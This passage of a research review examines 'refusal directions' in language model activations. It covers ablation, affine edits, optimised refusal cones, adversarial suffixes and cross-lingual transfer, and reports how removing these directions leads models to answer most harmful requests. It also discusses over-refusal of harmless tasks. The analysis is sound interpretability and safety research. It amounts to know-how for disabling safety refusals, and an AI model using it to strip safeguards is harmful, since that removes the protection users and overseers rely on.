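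The paper's own data limit the first claim. Llama 2's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, tells the model to avoid harmful content. With the direction removed from every layer, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without this prompt, but only 4.4% with it. Qwen 7B, by contrast, gave harmful answers to 75% to 79% of requests whether it had no system prompt, its own short one or Llama 2's. So the direction may be necessary for refusal in one model and context but not in another.

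The addition test shows that adding a vector of a certain length is enough to cause refusal, but real refusals might arise differently. An experiment that changed only the prompt provides better evidence on this point. It used an adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly meaningless text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced the component along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This links the direction to the model's normal processing, although Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix in one model.

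### Random directions and matched lengths

A large enough edit along any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the refusal direction with others to show that its effects are specific to it. The 2024 paper reports no comparison with random directions.

Later studies mostly support the original result. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotating within a plane made of two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a direction for declining to answer, including when a question is ambiguous or beyond the model's knowledge. Random directions caused no clear systematic change, though the test was run only once.

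The length of the vector also matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a steering vector with three random vectors of the same length and with a vector from a probe trained on shuffled labels. None of these four controls had an effect at moderate lengths. When the vectors were longer than the activation itself, one of the random vectors partly suppressed refusals. If a control vector is shorter than the steering vector, a difference in their effects could therefore be due to length rather than direction.

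Matching the size of a control edit is harder for ablation, because the size depends on the activation's component along the ablated direction. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to a typical activation, so ablating it hardly changes the activation and probably won't change the model's behavior. A fairer control would move the activation as far as ablating the refusal direction does.

One random vector is also not enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered events in generated stories, a single random direction shifted the outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points at the higher steering strengths. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), a study of symbolic tasks, used a fuller set of controls. It compared each real edit with 32 random edits of exactly the same length, one edit with shuffled labels, and four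 edits that should have changed nothing.

Even good random controls don't rule out every other explanation for a direction's effect. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steer at a fixed strength but often do when the strength adapts to the context. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for unrelated traits can also change refusal rates. A refusal direction should therefore be compared with other meaningful directions as well as random ones.

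### What the direction means

A request for a computer virus differs from a request for a Memorial Day speech in topic, wording, harmfulness and whether the model refuses it. The difference in means includes all of these. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could instead represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

Some of their results suggest that the direction partly represents harm. Base models only continue text and do not refuse requests. Yet in the four they examined, activations on harmful prompts were already closer to the chat model's refusal direction than activations on harmless prompts, so the direction probably represents more than the decision to refuse. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This is weaker evidence, since the model may just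 have reproduced a standard refusal.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, separated harm from refusal more directly. They used a system prompt to make models refuse everything, then computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference could not simply reflect whether the model refused. They tested the resulting direction without the system prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating it led to harmful answers on 84% of harmful requests, compared with 62% for the usual direction. In Qwen2.5-72B, it led to harmful answers on only 17%, compared with about 88% for the usual direction. A contrast in harm, topic and wording is therefore enough to find a direction that controls refusal in Llama, but the contrast in refusal seems to matter much more in the large Qwen model. The separation is imperfect because a model might still refuse harmful requests more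 firmly than harmless ones under such a prompt.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites Petrov's finding that comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics gave no working refusal direction. The usual direction may depend partly on topic, or the matched prompts may have been too similar to leave a measurable difference.

Ablation also appears to leave some knowledge of harm intact. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama-3 8B which of five requests it should reject, it chose the same three as the original model, though its explanations were incoherent. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, amplifying the direction that best detected harm did not control refusal, which fits the idea of a separate harmfulness direction.

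### Refusal as an affine function

A linear function has the form w·x, so it is zero when x is zero. An affine function adds a constant, as in w·x + b. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that work on refusal had not clearly distinguished the two. Ablation overshoots, as in the earlier toy case, unless harmless prompts have a component of zero along the refusal direction. Training does not force that component to be zero, and typical activations lie far from zero.

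Their alternative measures refusal from a reference point, the mean harmless activation m. Let d be the full difference-in-means vector and r the same vector scaled to length one. The affine edit is

x′ = x − (x·r)r + (m·r)r + αd

The second term removes the component along r, as in ablation. The third adds back the average component for harmless prompts. The last adds an amount of refusal set by α, so that α = 0 leaves the component at the harmless average and α = 1 moves it to the harmful average.

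In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless prompts had a mean first entry of 1 and harmful prompts a mean of 3, so d = (2, 0). The table shows the first entry after each edit.

| Edit | Harmless prompt, starting at 1 | Harmful prompt, starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting d | −1 | 1 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding d | 3 | 5 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 3 | 3 |

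Only the affine edit moves the activations for both kinds of prompt to a region where the activations of real prompts lie. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts the origin without losing information. This shift doesn't change the effect of the affine edit, but it may change the effect of ablation.

In the table, subtraction moves a harmless prompt twice as far as ablation does. Measurements by Arditi and colleagues fit this. Subtracting d reduced refusal about as much as ablation did, but it disturbed the models more on harmless prompts. For Llama-3 8B, the loss on the model's own replies to such prompts (a measure of how poorly it predicts each next token) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

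Setting an entry to zero can also mislead researchers about what its direction does. In the earlier example, violent requests lie at (3, 1), fraudulent ones lie at (1, 3), and the model refuses when the two entries sum to more than 3. Ablating the first entry of a fraud request gives (0, 3), which sums to exactly 3, so the model complies. The violence direction then appears necessary for refusing fraud. The affine edit leaves the request at (1, 3), and the model still refuses.

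Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models and report that it controlled refusal more precisely than earlier methods. In Llama 3 8B, adding d in varying amounts left harmful and harmless prompts with different refusal rates, while the affine edit brought the two rates much closer. The contrast was clearest in a version of RWKV v5, which uses a running state instead of attention. The model produced random characters after ablation but coherent text with the affine edit.

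The edit still controlled refusal imperfectly. It worked best when its targets lay somewhat beyond the two averages, which should not be necessary if the component along r fully determines refusal. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that the edit does not remove all the information about refusal. A more thorough method of linear erasure did not help and often made the results worse.

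Later comparisons of ablation and the affine edit gave mixed results. In *COSMIC*, Siu and colleagues found that ablation led to harmful answers on about 88% of requests in Qwen2.5-72B, against 57% for the affine edit. In Gemma-2-9B, the figures were about 47% for ablation and 78% for the affine edit. These figures do not isolate the effect of the reference point, because ablation changed activations in every layer and the affine edit in only one. In *SteeringSafety*, the affine edit reduced refusal more relative to its side effects in both models where the two edits could be compared. In the third model, Gemma-2-2B, no ablation direction passed the check for side effects.

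Some results fit neither a linear nor an affine account. In *COSMIC*, Siu and colleagues also tried to restore refusal in five models that had little of it left, by adding a refusal vector. Adding it once reduced harmful answers by 10 to 20 percentage points, but adding two or three times as much gave erratic results. In Gemma-2-9B, the larger amounts led to more harmful answers than adding nothing. If refusal rose steadily along the direction, adding more of the vector should never reduce it. Siu and colleagues conclude that either refusal is not a simple linear or affine function or their vector does not capture it properly. A third possibility is that the larger vectors pushed activations outside the range in which the model works normally, as the overlong random vector may have done.

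## Searching for more directions by optimisation

A difference-in-means vector depends on the two sets of prompts that a researcher compares. A researcher can instead specify what adding and removing a refusal direction should do, then use an optimiser to adjust a vector until it has those effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues tried this on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found many vectors that had these effects, including some at right angles to the difference-in-means direction.

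### Three training aims

The search begins with a random vector r and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A loss function measures how far r falls short of its aims. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each entry of r were slightly larger or smaller, moves r a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

- Addition. With r added, the model should refuse harmless requests.
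- Removal. With r ablated, the model should answer harmful requests that it normally refuses.
- Retention. With r ablated, the model's predictions on harmless requests should match those of the unedited model.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues also checked for side effects, but only to choose among vectors they had already computed, whereas the third term here influences the vector during optimisation.

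Wollschläger and colleagues also require that refusal become steadily more likely as more of r is added. The addition term does not enforce this, because it adds r at only one strength. They checked the requirement separately, on vectors found for Gemma 2 2B.

The first two terms need example replies for the model to imitate. Wollschläger and colleagues generated these by editing each model with its difference-in-means direction, so the optimiser searches for vectors that reproduce the effects of that edit, whether or not they work through the same mechanism.

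### Fewer side effects

The optimised direction was no better at removing refusal. Ablating either direction led to harmful answers on an average of 72% of test requests across the seven models, according to an automated judge. Ablating the optimised direction did less damage to other abilities. The difference was clearest on TruthfulQA, where all 13 models in the 2024 study had lost accuracy. The table gives the scores in per cent.

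| Model | Unedited | Difference-in-means direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised direction reduced the loss by about 40% on average. In Gemma 2 9B the loss fell from 8.3 points to 4.4, but in Qwen 2.5 3B it was almost the same. Scores on school maths, science questions and general knowledge changed by less than three points with either direction.

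The two edits removed refusal about equally well, so some of the damage must come from the particular vector and not from the loss of refusal. One would expect this if the difference in means includes features of the prompts unrelated to refusal.

TruthfulQA scores still fell in every model, and the reason is less clear. Correcting a misconception and refusing a request may depend on some of the same activations, or the optimiser may not have found the best vector. In Qwen 2.5 3B, giving the retention term more weight reduced the side effects further, but above a certain weight the vector largely stopped removing refusal. This suggests that no single direction in this model controls only refusal.

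### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of working directions. They took N unit vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, and considered every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

This set is a cone. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither entry is negative. It contains (3, 4) but not (1, −1). The coefficients cannot be negative because subtracting a basis vector would work against refusal. The optimiser adjusted the basis vectors until they, and random vectors between them, all met the three aims.

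To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 vectors from it and ablated each one separately. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but in Gemma 2 2B the least effective vectors became much worse at five dimensions. In Qwen 2.5 models of every size, the least effective vectors got worse as the cones gained dimensions, and faster in the smaller models.

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for such directions, since activations have 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. But 1,536 dimensions can hold far more than five perpendicular directions, so width alone cannot be the limit. Comparing four models from one family also cannot separate the effect of width from the effects of other properties that change with size.

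Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions in a cone succeed on different prompts. For each harmful request, they sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and counted only the most effective. As a control, they randomly sampled the same number of replies using the single optimised direction. The cone did better with few samples, so its directions do seem to differ in which requests they affect. With many samples, the randomness of the replies mattered more than the choice of direction. The success rate rose with the cone's dimension up to four and then levelled off. The researchers take the plateau as a sign that the model has no fifth dimension of this kind, but the optimiser may have failed to find one.

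### Adding is an easier test than removing

A cone can exist even if later layers read refusal along just one line. Suppose the strength of refusal is w·x, where w has length one. Adding a unit vector b raises it by w·b, which is the cosine of the angle between b and w. Five perpendicular unit vectors, all equally close to w, each have a cosine of 1/√5 with w, or about 0.45, so adding any of them has about 45% of the effect of adding w. Every unit vector in the cone between them has at least that much effect, so one readout produces a five-dimensional cone of vectors that cause refusal when added.

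Suppressing refusal by removing a direction is harder than causing it by adding one. If a harmful prompt's activation x is a multiple of w, ablating b reduces w·x by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between b and w, which is only 20% for each of the five vectors. This fits the measurements in the Qwen 2.5 models, where nearly all sampled directions still caused refusal when added, even in cones where removing many of them no longer suppressed it. The category directions studied by Joad and colleagues show a related asymmetry, because they were nearly interchangeable in steering but ablation left other components of refusal in place.

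So the ablation results are the better evidence against a single line, but they are not conclusive. Ablation acts at every layer and token, so small reductions can accumulate. A 20% reduction may also be enough to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise only just refuse.

Later measurements suggest that the extra dimensions often add little. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reran the cone search on four Qwen models. Going from one direction to five raised the share of harmful answers from 67% to 72% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 76% to 79% in Qwen 3 1.7B, from 52% to 56% in Qwen 3 4B, and from 23% to 34% in Qwen 3 8B. The two automated judges agreed on only 84% of replies, so the smaller differences are weak evidence of a real gain.

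Winninger also extracted directions with a nonlinear classifier. Removing several of these together reduced refusal much more than removing the first alone, especially in the 8B model. Yet in that model, adding the secondary directions hardly caused refusal. The second caused refusal on some sentences before the output turned to nonsense, and the fifth never did. These vectors would therefore not count as refusal directions under Wollschläger and colleagues' definition. Winninger leaves open whether the weak effect of adding them comes from the geometry of refusal or a mistake in the implementation.

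The number of directions that work can also differ from the number needed to control refusal. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control a behaviour reliably. They found that one dimension is enough for refusals that result from safety training, although several distinct directions give comparable control. For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions did not capture all the variation.

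### Why perpendicular directions still interact

If v and r are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged at that point in the model, but may still change it in later layers. Suppose a layer adds the first entry of an activation to the second whenever the first is positive, so it turns (2, 1) into (2, 3). If a researcher ablates the first entry beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged. The ablation has lowered the second entry of the layer's output from 3 to 1, even though the two entries lie along perpendicular directions.

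Wollschläger and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then tracked the cosine between each direction and the activations on 128 harmful prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v satisfy it if, at every layer,

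cos(x, r) is the same with and without v ablated, and

cos(x, v) is the same with and without r ablated

To find independent directions, they added a fourth term to the loss that penalises changes in these cosines across the first 90% of layers. Training makes the changes small but does not eliminate them, so the directions are only approximately independent. After finding the first, they searched for more directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those already found. Each new direction was less effective than the one before, but all removed refusal significantly better than random vectors did.

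If r is perpendicular to v (r·v = 0), harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along r, at least at the layer and token that v came from, because v is the difference between their averages. Ablating r there removes the same average amount from both. The edit may reduce refusal by removing something the model needs in order to refuse, without removing its representation of the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

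The affine edit could help test this. It resets a component to its harmless average, so along r it would not move the average harmful prompt. If ablation reduced refusal and the affine edit did not, the constant missing from ablation would explain the reduction. Wollschläger and colleagues used only ablation and subtraction.

The researchers checked whether a model's input can affect an independent direction, which is relevant to the concern that an optimiser might find a dormant pathway. They optimised text at the end of harmful prompts to reduce the activations' component along the first independent direction and to make the model comply. The component fell considerably, and the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. Text alone can therefore move activations along this direction. But the text was also optimised for compliance, so the experiment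 does not show that this movement caused the model to comply.

### Many directions, one mechanism?

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They acknowledge that optimising all the directions on the same target replies may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Since those replies came from the difference-in-means edit, the search could also miss any kind of refusal that this edit does not affect.

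The opposite worry is that the search finds many vectors for a single mechanism. The earlier argument about non-identifiability shows that different vectors can have the same effect, and experiments on other behaviours suggest that this is common when researchers optimise steering vectors. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to reproduce what a model had gained from reinforcement learning. They trained one set of vectors, one for each chosen layer, then a second set perpendicular to the first, and so on. On a science benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. The decline was smaller in larger models, much as larger Qwen models support larger refusal cones. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar experiment with three perpendicular vectors, in which each vector gave lower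 accuracy than the one before. The number of vectors that work evidently depends on the set-up, and the trend with model size may not be specific to refusal.

The main reply to this worry is that the effects of the independent directions add up. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated more and more of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the share of harmful answers rose with each one added. Ablating four or more produced a larger share than ablating the difference-in-means direction, though each further direction added less. By contrast, ablating several difference-in-means directions together, each taken from a different layer, was no more effective than ablating one.

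This result shows that the independent directions are not duplicates of one another. It does not show that they belong to separate mechanisms, because a single readout predicts the same thing. If refusal is w·x, ablating perpendicular directions r₁ to r_k lowers it by

(x·r₁)(w·r₁) + (x·r₂)(w·r₂) + … + (x·r_k)(w·r_k)

Each direction contributes its own term, so the effects add up even though there is only one w. Representational independence does not rule this out either, because it tests whether one direction affects how strongly another is present, not whether later layers combine the two. In the earlier example, the violence and fraud entries could be completely independent even though the model refused according to their sum.

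Researchers could establish separate mechanisms by showing either that different components of the model respond to different directions, or that each direction controls refusal of a different kind of request. The test with several sampled directions per prompt is some evidence of the latter, but it covered only one model and didn't identify which requests went with which direction.

### Directions in the effects of safety training

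A different line of work avoids the optimiser's freedom by looking at what safety training changes. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recognise harmful requests hidden in disguises such as fiction and role-play. They compared its activations before and after, and fitted a linear map:

x after training ≈ Wx + b

If training had no effect, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The matrix W − I therefore describes how the shift depends on the input. Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, which measures how much it contributes to the shift. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up a chosen fraction of the total. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, their squares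 are 9, 1 and 1. The first direction accounts for 82% of the total and the first two for 91%, so the effective rank is 1 at an 80% threshold and 2 at a 90% threshold.

Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction and several smaller ones. In later layers, the dominant direction predicted refusal with high accuracy, and removing it at layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. The smaller directions responded to features of the disguise. At layer 14, one responded to words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. Removing a third stopped the model from refusing one family of disguised requests but not the others, a kind of selective effect that the cone experiments lack.

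The number of directions depended on the layer and on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, the effective rank kept rising through the last layer. The difference may be partly due to the tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the supervised version trained the model to label prompts "safe" or "unsafe", and choosing between two labels needs only one dimension at the output.

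Wollschläger and colleagues cite this work by Pan and colleagues as further evidence of independent refusal directions, but its results suggest that several features feed into one main direction. When Pan and colleagues traced the dominant direction at layer 25 back to layer 14, they found that the smaller directions contributed to it, some positively and some negatively. Removing most of the smaller directions also changed the component along the dominant one and reduced refusal. Puzzlingly, the model refused less even though the removal moved the activations of harmful prompts further from those of benign prompts along the dominant direction. Either the dominant direction does not fully determine refusal, or the edit pushed activations outside their normal range.

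The wording of the training data can also affect how many directions carry refusal. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. The stable rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 11/9, or about 1.2, if the singular values are 3, 1 and 1. For the differences between individual harmful prompts and the harmless average, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3 across sets of 60 prompts.

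Labunets suggests that this is partly because refusals often begin with the same words. If every training example teaches the model to begin with "I'm sorry", each one pushes its activations in a similar direction. To test this, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening tokens, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. In copies with more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and removing one direction reduced refusal less. The experiment used only 40 questions and one small model. It also did not test removing several directions at once, so varied openings may spread refusal over more directions without making it harder to remove completely.

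## Comparing directions across kinds of refusal and across languages

Chat models may decline a request because it is harmful, because it asks for something they cannot do, or because it leaves out information they need. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from harmful requests in English. If refusal has a single direction, other kinds of refusal and other languages should yield much the same vector.

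### Eleven kinds of refusal

For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from each of 11 sets of prompts. Seven sets consist of unsafe or inappropriate requests, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The prompts in the other four sets call for a refusal or a question in return because they:

- ask for something the model cannot do, such as transcribing a recording
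- treat the model as a person with a body or a past
- leave out necessary information
- have no definite answer

Each direction is the difference in means between 32 prompts from one set and 32 harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. A clustering algorithm split the directions into a safety group and a group for the other four sets. The published cosines average 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the two.

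The directions also depend somewhat on which benchmark the data come from. One benchmark, CoCoNot, supplied all four non-safety sets and one of the safety sets. The direction from that safety set belongs with those from the other safety sets, but its average cosine with the four non-safety directions is 0.64, compared with 0.38 for the safety directions from other benchmarks.

Cosines around 0.5 can arise without a partly shared refusal direction, because ten of the 11 directions subtract an average over harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose the averages for set A, set B and the harmless pool form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless average to A and to B are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, even though A and B have no more in common with each other than either has with the harmless prompts.

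Sampling noise explains little of the variation between sets. When Joad and colleagues took repeated samples of 32 prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. These figures overstate the stability of the smallest categories, which had only about 50 prompts, because any two samples shared at least 14. But the result was similar for a pool of almost 20,000 examples, where directions from small, separate samples had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool.

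Topic is harder to rule out. Joad and colleagues used a language model to label the subject of every prompt and found that each of the 11 sets covered many subjects, always including politics and law. But two sets can cover the same subjects in very different proportions, which would still separate their averages.

In a more direct test, a language model rewrote the 32 prompts behind a direction to invite another kind of refusal while keeping their subject. The researchers then recomputed the direction and steered Gemma with it. When the rewrite turned unsafe requests into requests beyond a language model's abilities, steering raised the number of replies that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. None of the other five rewrites changed the count by more than 7. The researchers compared these counts with those from the unsteered model rather than the model steered along the original direction,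 so the test does not isolate the effect of the rewriting.

### Why different directions steer alike

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each kind. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% for both kinds. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B mostly behaved the same way. The clearest exception was the missing-information direction in Qwen, where the steered model refused only 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones.

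Once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions can no longer show. Weaker steering is a better test, and an appendix reports it for Gemma. At a strength of 30, the seven safety directions made the model refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse only 38% to 40%. (The unedited model should refuse 50% on this test, so the appendix may have used other prompts.)

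The non-safety directions had similar effects to the crime direction, but at higher strengths. When steered at strength 60 with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the model refused 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. With the crime direction at strength 30, it refused 98% and 66%. So the directions seem to reach much the same trade-off at different strengths. However, the model still refused at least 89% of harmful prompts under the weakest steering, so there was little room for the trade-offs to differ.

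A shared component is enough to explain why different directions act as one control. Suppose each direction has the form

dᵢ = (u + sᵢ)/√2

where u is common to all the directions and sᵢ is specific to one kind of refusal. All these component vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then 0.5. Adding dᵢ at strength α moves the activation by about 0.71α along u. If whether the model refuses depends only on the component along u, every direction turns the same knob. A direction with a smaller share of u simply needs more strength, as Gemma's non-safety directions did.

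The parts specific to each kind of refusal could affect how the model refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it cited its own limits in all 25 replies they classified. With the direction for missing information, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals. Most safety directions produced safety refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for treating the model as a person also led most often to safety refusals. An analysis with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many small features, also found a shared core alongside more specialised features.

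As with the cones, the directions are less interchangeable for ablation than for steering. If a prompt's activation lies along dⱼ, ablating dᵢ removes only half of its component along u, so the model may still refuse. In Gemma, ablating a direction computed from safety prompts reduced refusal from 100% to between 34% and 45% on the four non-safety sets, and to 15% or less on the safety sets.

After the edit, Llama and Qwen still refused between 11% and 49% of the non-safety requests. Joad and colleagues had selected these prompts because Gemma refused them, so the figures do not show how much the edit changed the other two models. Llama also still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety set, so the remaining refusals were not limited to non-safety requests.

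The choice of prompts affected ablation far more than one would expect from the cosines. In Gemma, removing the direction computed from one sample of the WildGuardMix dataset reversed 2% of refusals, while removing the direction computed from another sample of the same size reversed 76%. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 35% to 46% of refusals on average, and in Qwen the result ranged from 17% to 64% depending on the random sample. Joad and colleagues report that this direction reversed 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, which they take as evidence of a shared core, but their appendix gives those figures for other selections of prompts.

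### Over-refusal in different tasks

Maskey and colleagues obtained over-refusals from Llama-3.1-8B by applying ordinary tasks to alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". For harmful requests, ablating one direction cut refusal from 65% or 68% to 20%. The two starting rates come from different tables in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference.

Over-refusals were less uniform than harmful refusals. In the middle layers, prompts clustered by task, and over-refused prompts lay inside their task's cluster, close to prompts the model had answered. The direction from answered to over-refused prompts differed by task. The overall over-refusal direction reached a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. Accounting for 80% of the variation in activations also took more principal components for over-refusals.

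The evidence for these differences is thin. All 48 over-refusals came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, while 74 of the 157 answered prompts came from two other tasks that had no over-refusals. The overall direction is computed by subtracting the average activation of all the answered prompts, so it must include some of the difference between tasks. The number of principal components has a similar weakness, because it measures how much the activations vary for any reason, including the task. A varied set of prompts can need many components and still share one direction that controls refusal.

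Maskey and colleagues later repeated the analysis with 12 tasks and three models. They measured how much of each set of task-specific directions the single best direction captured:

| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The gap is large only in Llama. The cosine between the two refusal directions was also higher than in the first experiment, at 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. Maskey and colleagues accept that the contrast is well established only in Llama.

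Joad and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Gemma 2 9B. They took the average activation for harmless prompts the model refused and subtracted the average for harmless prompts it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual direction from harmful prompts. (One of their 11 sets is labeled "over-refusal", but its direction appears to contrast unsafe prompts with safe ones.) The models differ, but the difference in prompts may matter more. A translation task can contain a harmful request, so it may produce much of the same activation as an ordinary harmful request, while a harmless question that only sounds dangerous may not.

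Maskey and colleagues also tried steering that depends on the task, using a method from their earlier work. Over-refusal fell from 55% to 0%, but refusal of harmful requests also fell by more than half, from 65% to 30%. Ablating the single direction did worse on both measures, leaving over-refusal at 25% and refusal of harmful requests at 20%.

This improvement fits the idea that over-refusal depends on the task, but the choice of layer also matters. Steering at layer 30 alone reduced over-refusal to about 18%, compared with 25% for the single direction. A fair test of the geometry would keep the layers and edit size fixed and change only whether the direction depends on the task.

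### Refusal in other languages

Translating a request changes its form but keeps its subject and intent. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 languages using translated harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the English refusal direction almost eliminated refusal in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai transferred about as well. Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the directions being nearly parallel.

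The term "safety-aligned" in the title limits the claim to languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. Yoruba, the main exception, was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study, meaning one with little text and few tools for training language models.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the method in Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. At the layer used to extract the English direction, only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. The Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially, and the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered in each language after Ivanova removed a direction.

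| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high numbers for Bashkir and Tajik are misleading because the model answered most harmful requests in those languages even with no direction removed. Ivanova therefore divides each increase by the largest increase possible. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, and removing the Tajik direction made no difference in Tajik.

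Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase, compared with 30% in English. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any of the four languages is therefore too strong for the Tajik direction.

The method yields a refusal direction only if the model refuses most harmful prompts, and in Bashkir it refused about 12%. The failure of the Bashkir direction therefore does not show that refusal works differently in Bashkir. A better test would compare the harmful prompts that the model refused with those it answered, although the sample would be small.

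The English direction, by contrast, still had a strong effect in these languages. Adding it reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian. This suggests that all four languages share much of the mechanism that controls refusal, even where ordinary harmful requests rarely activate it.

Some of the divergence also comes from the choice of layer. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. Translation errors could matter too, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not native knowledge of the three target languages.

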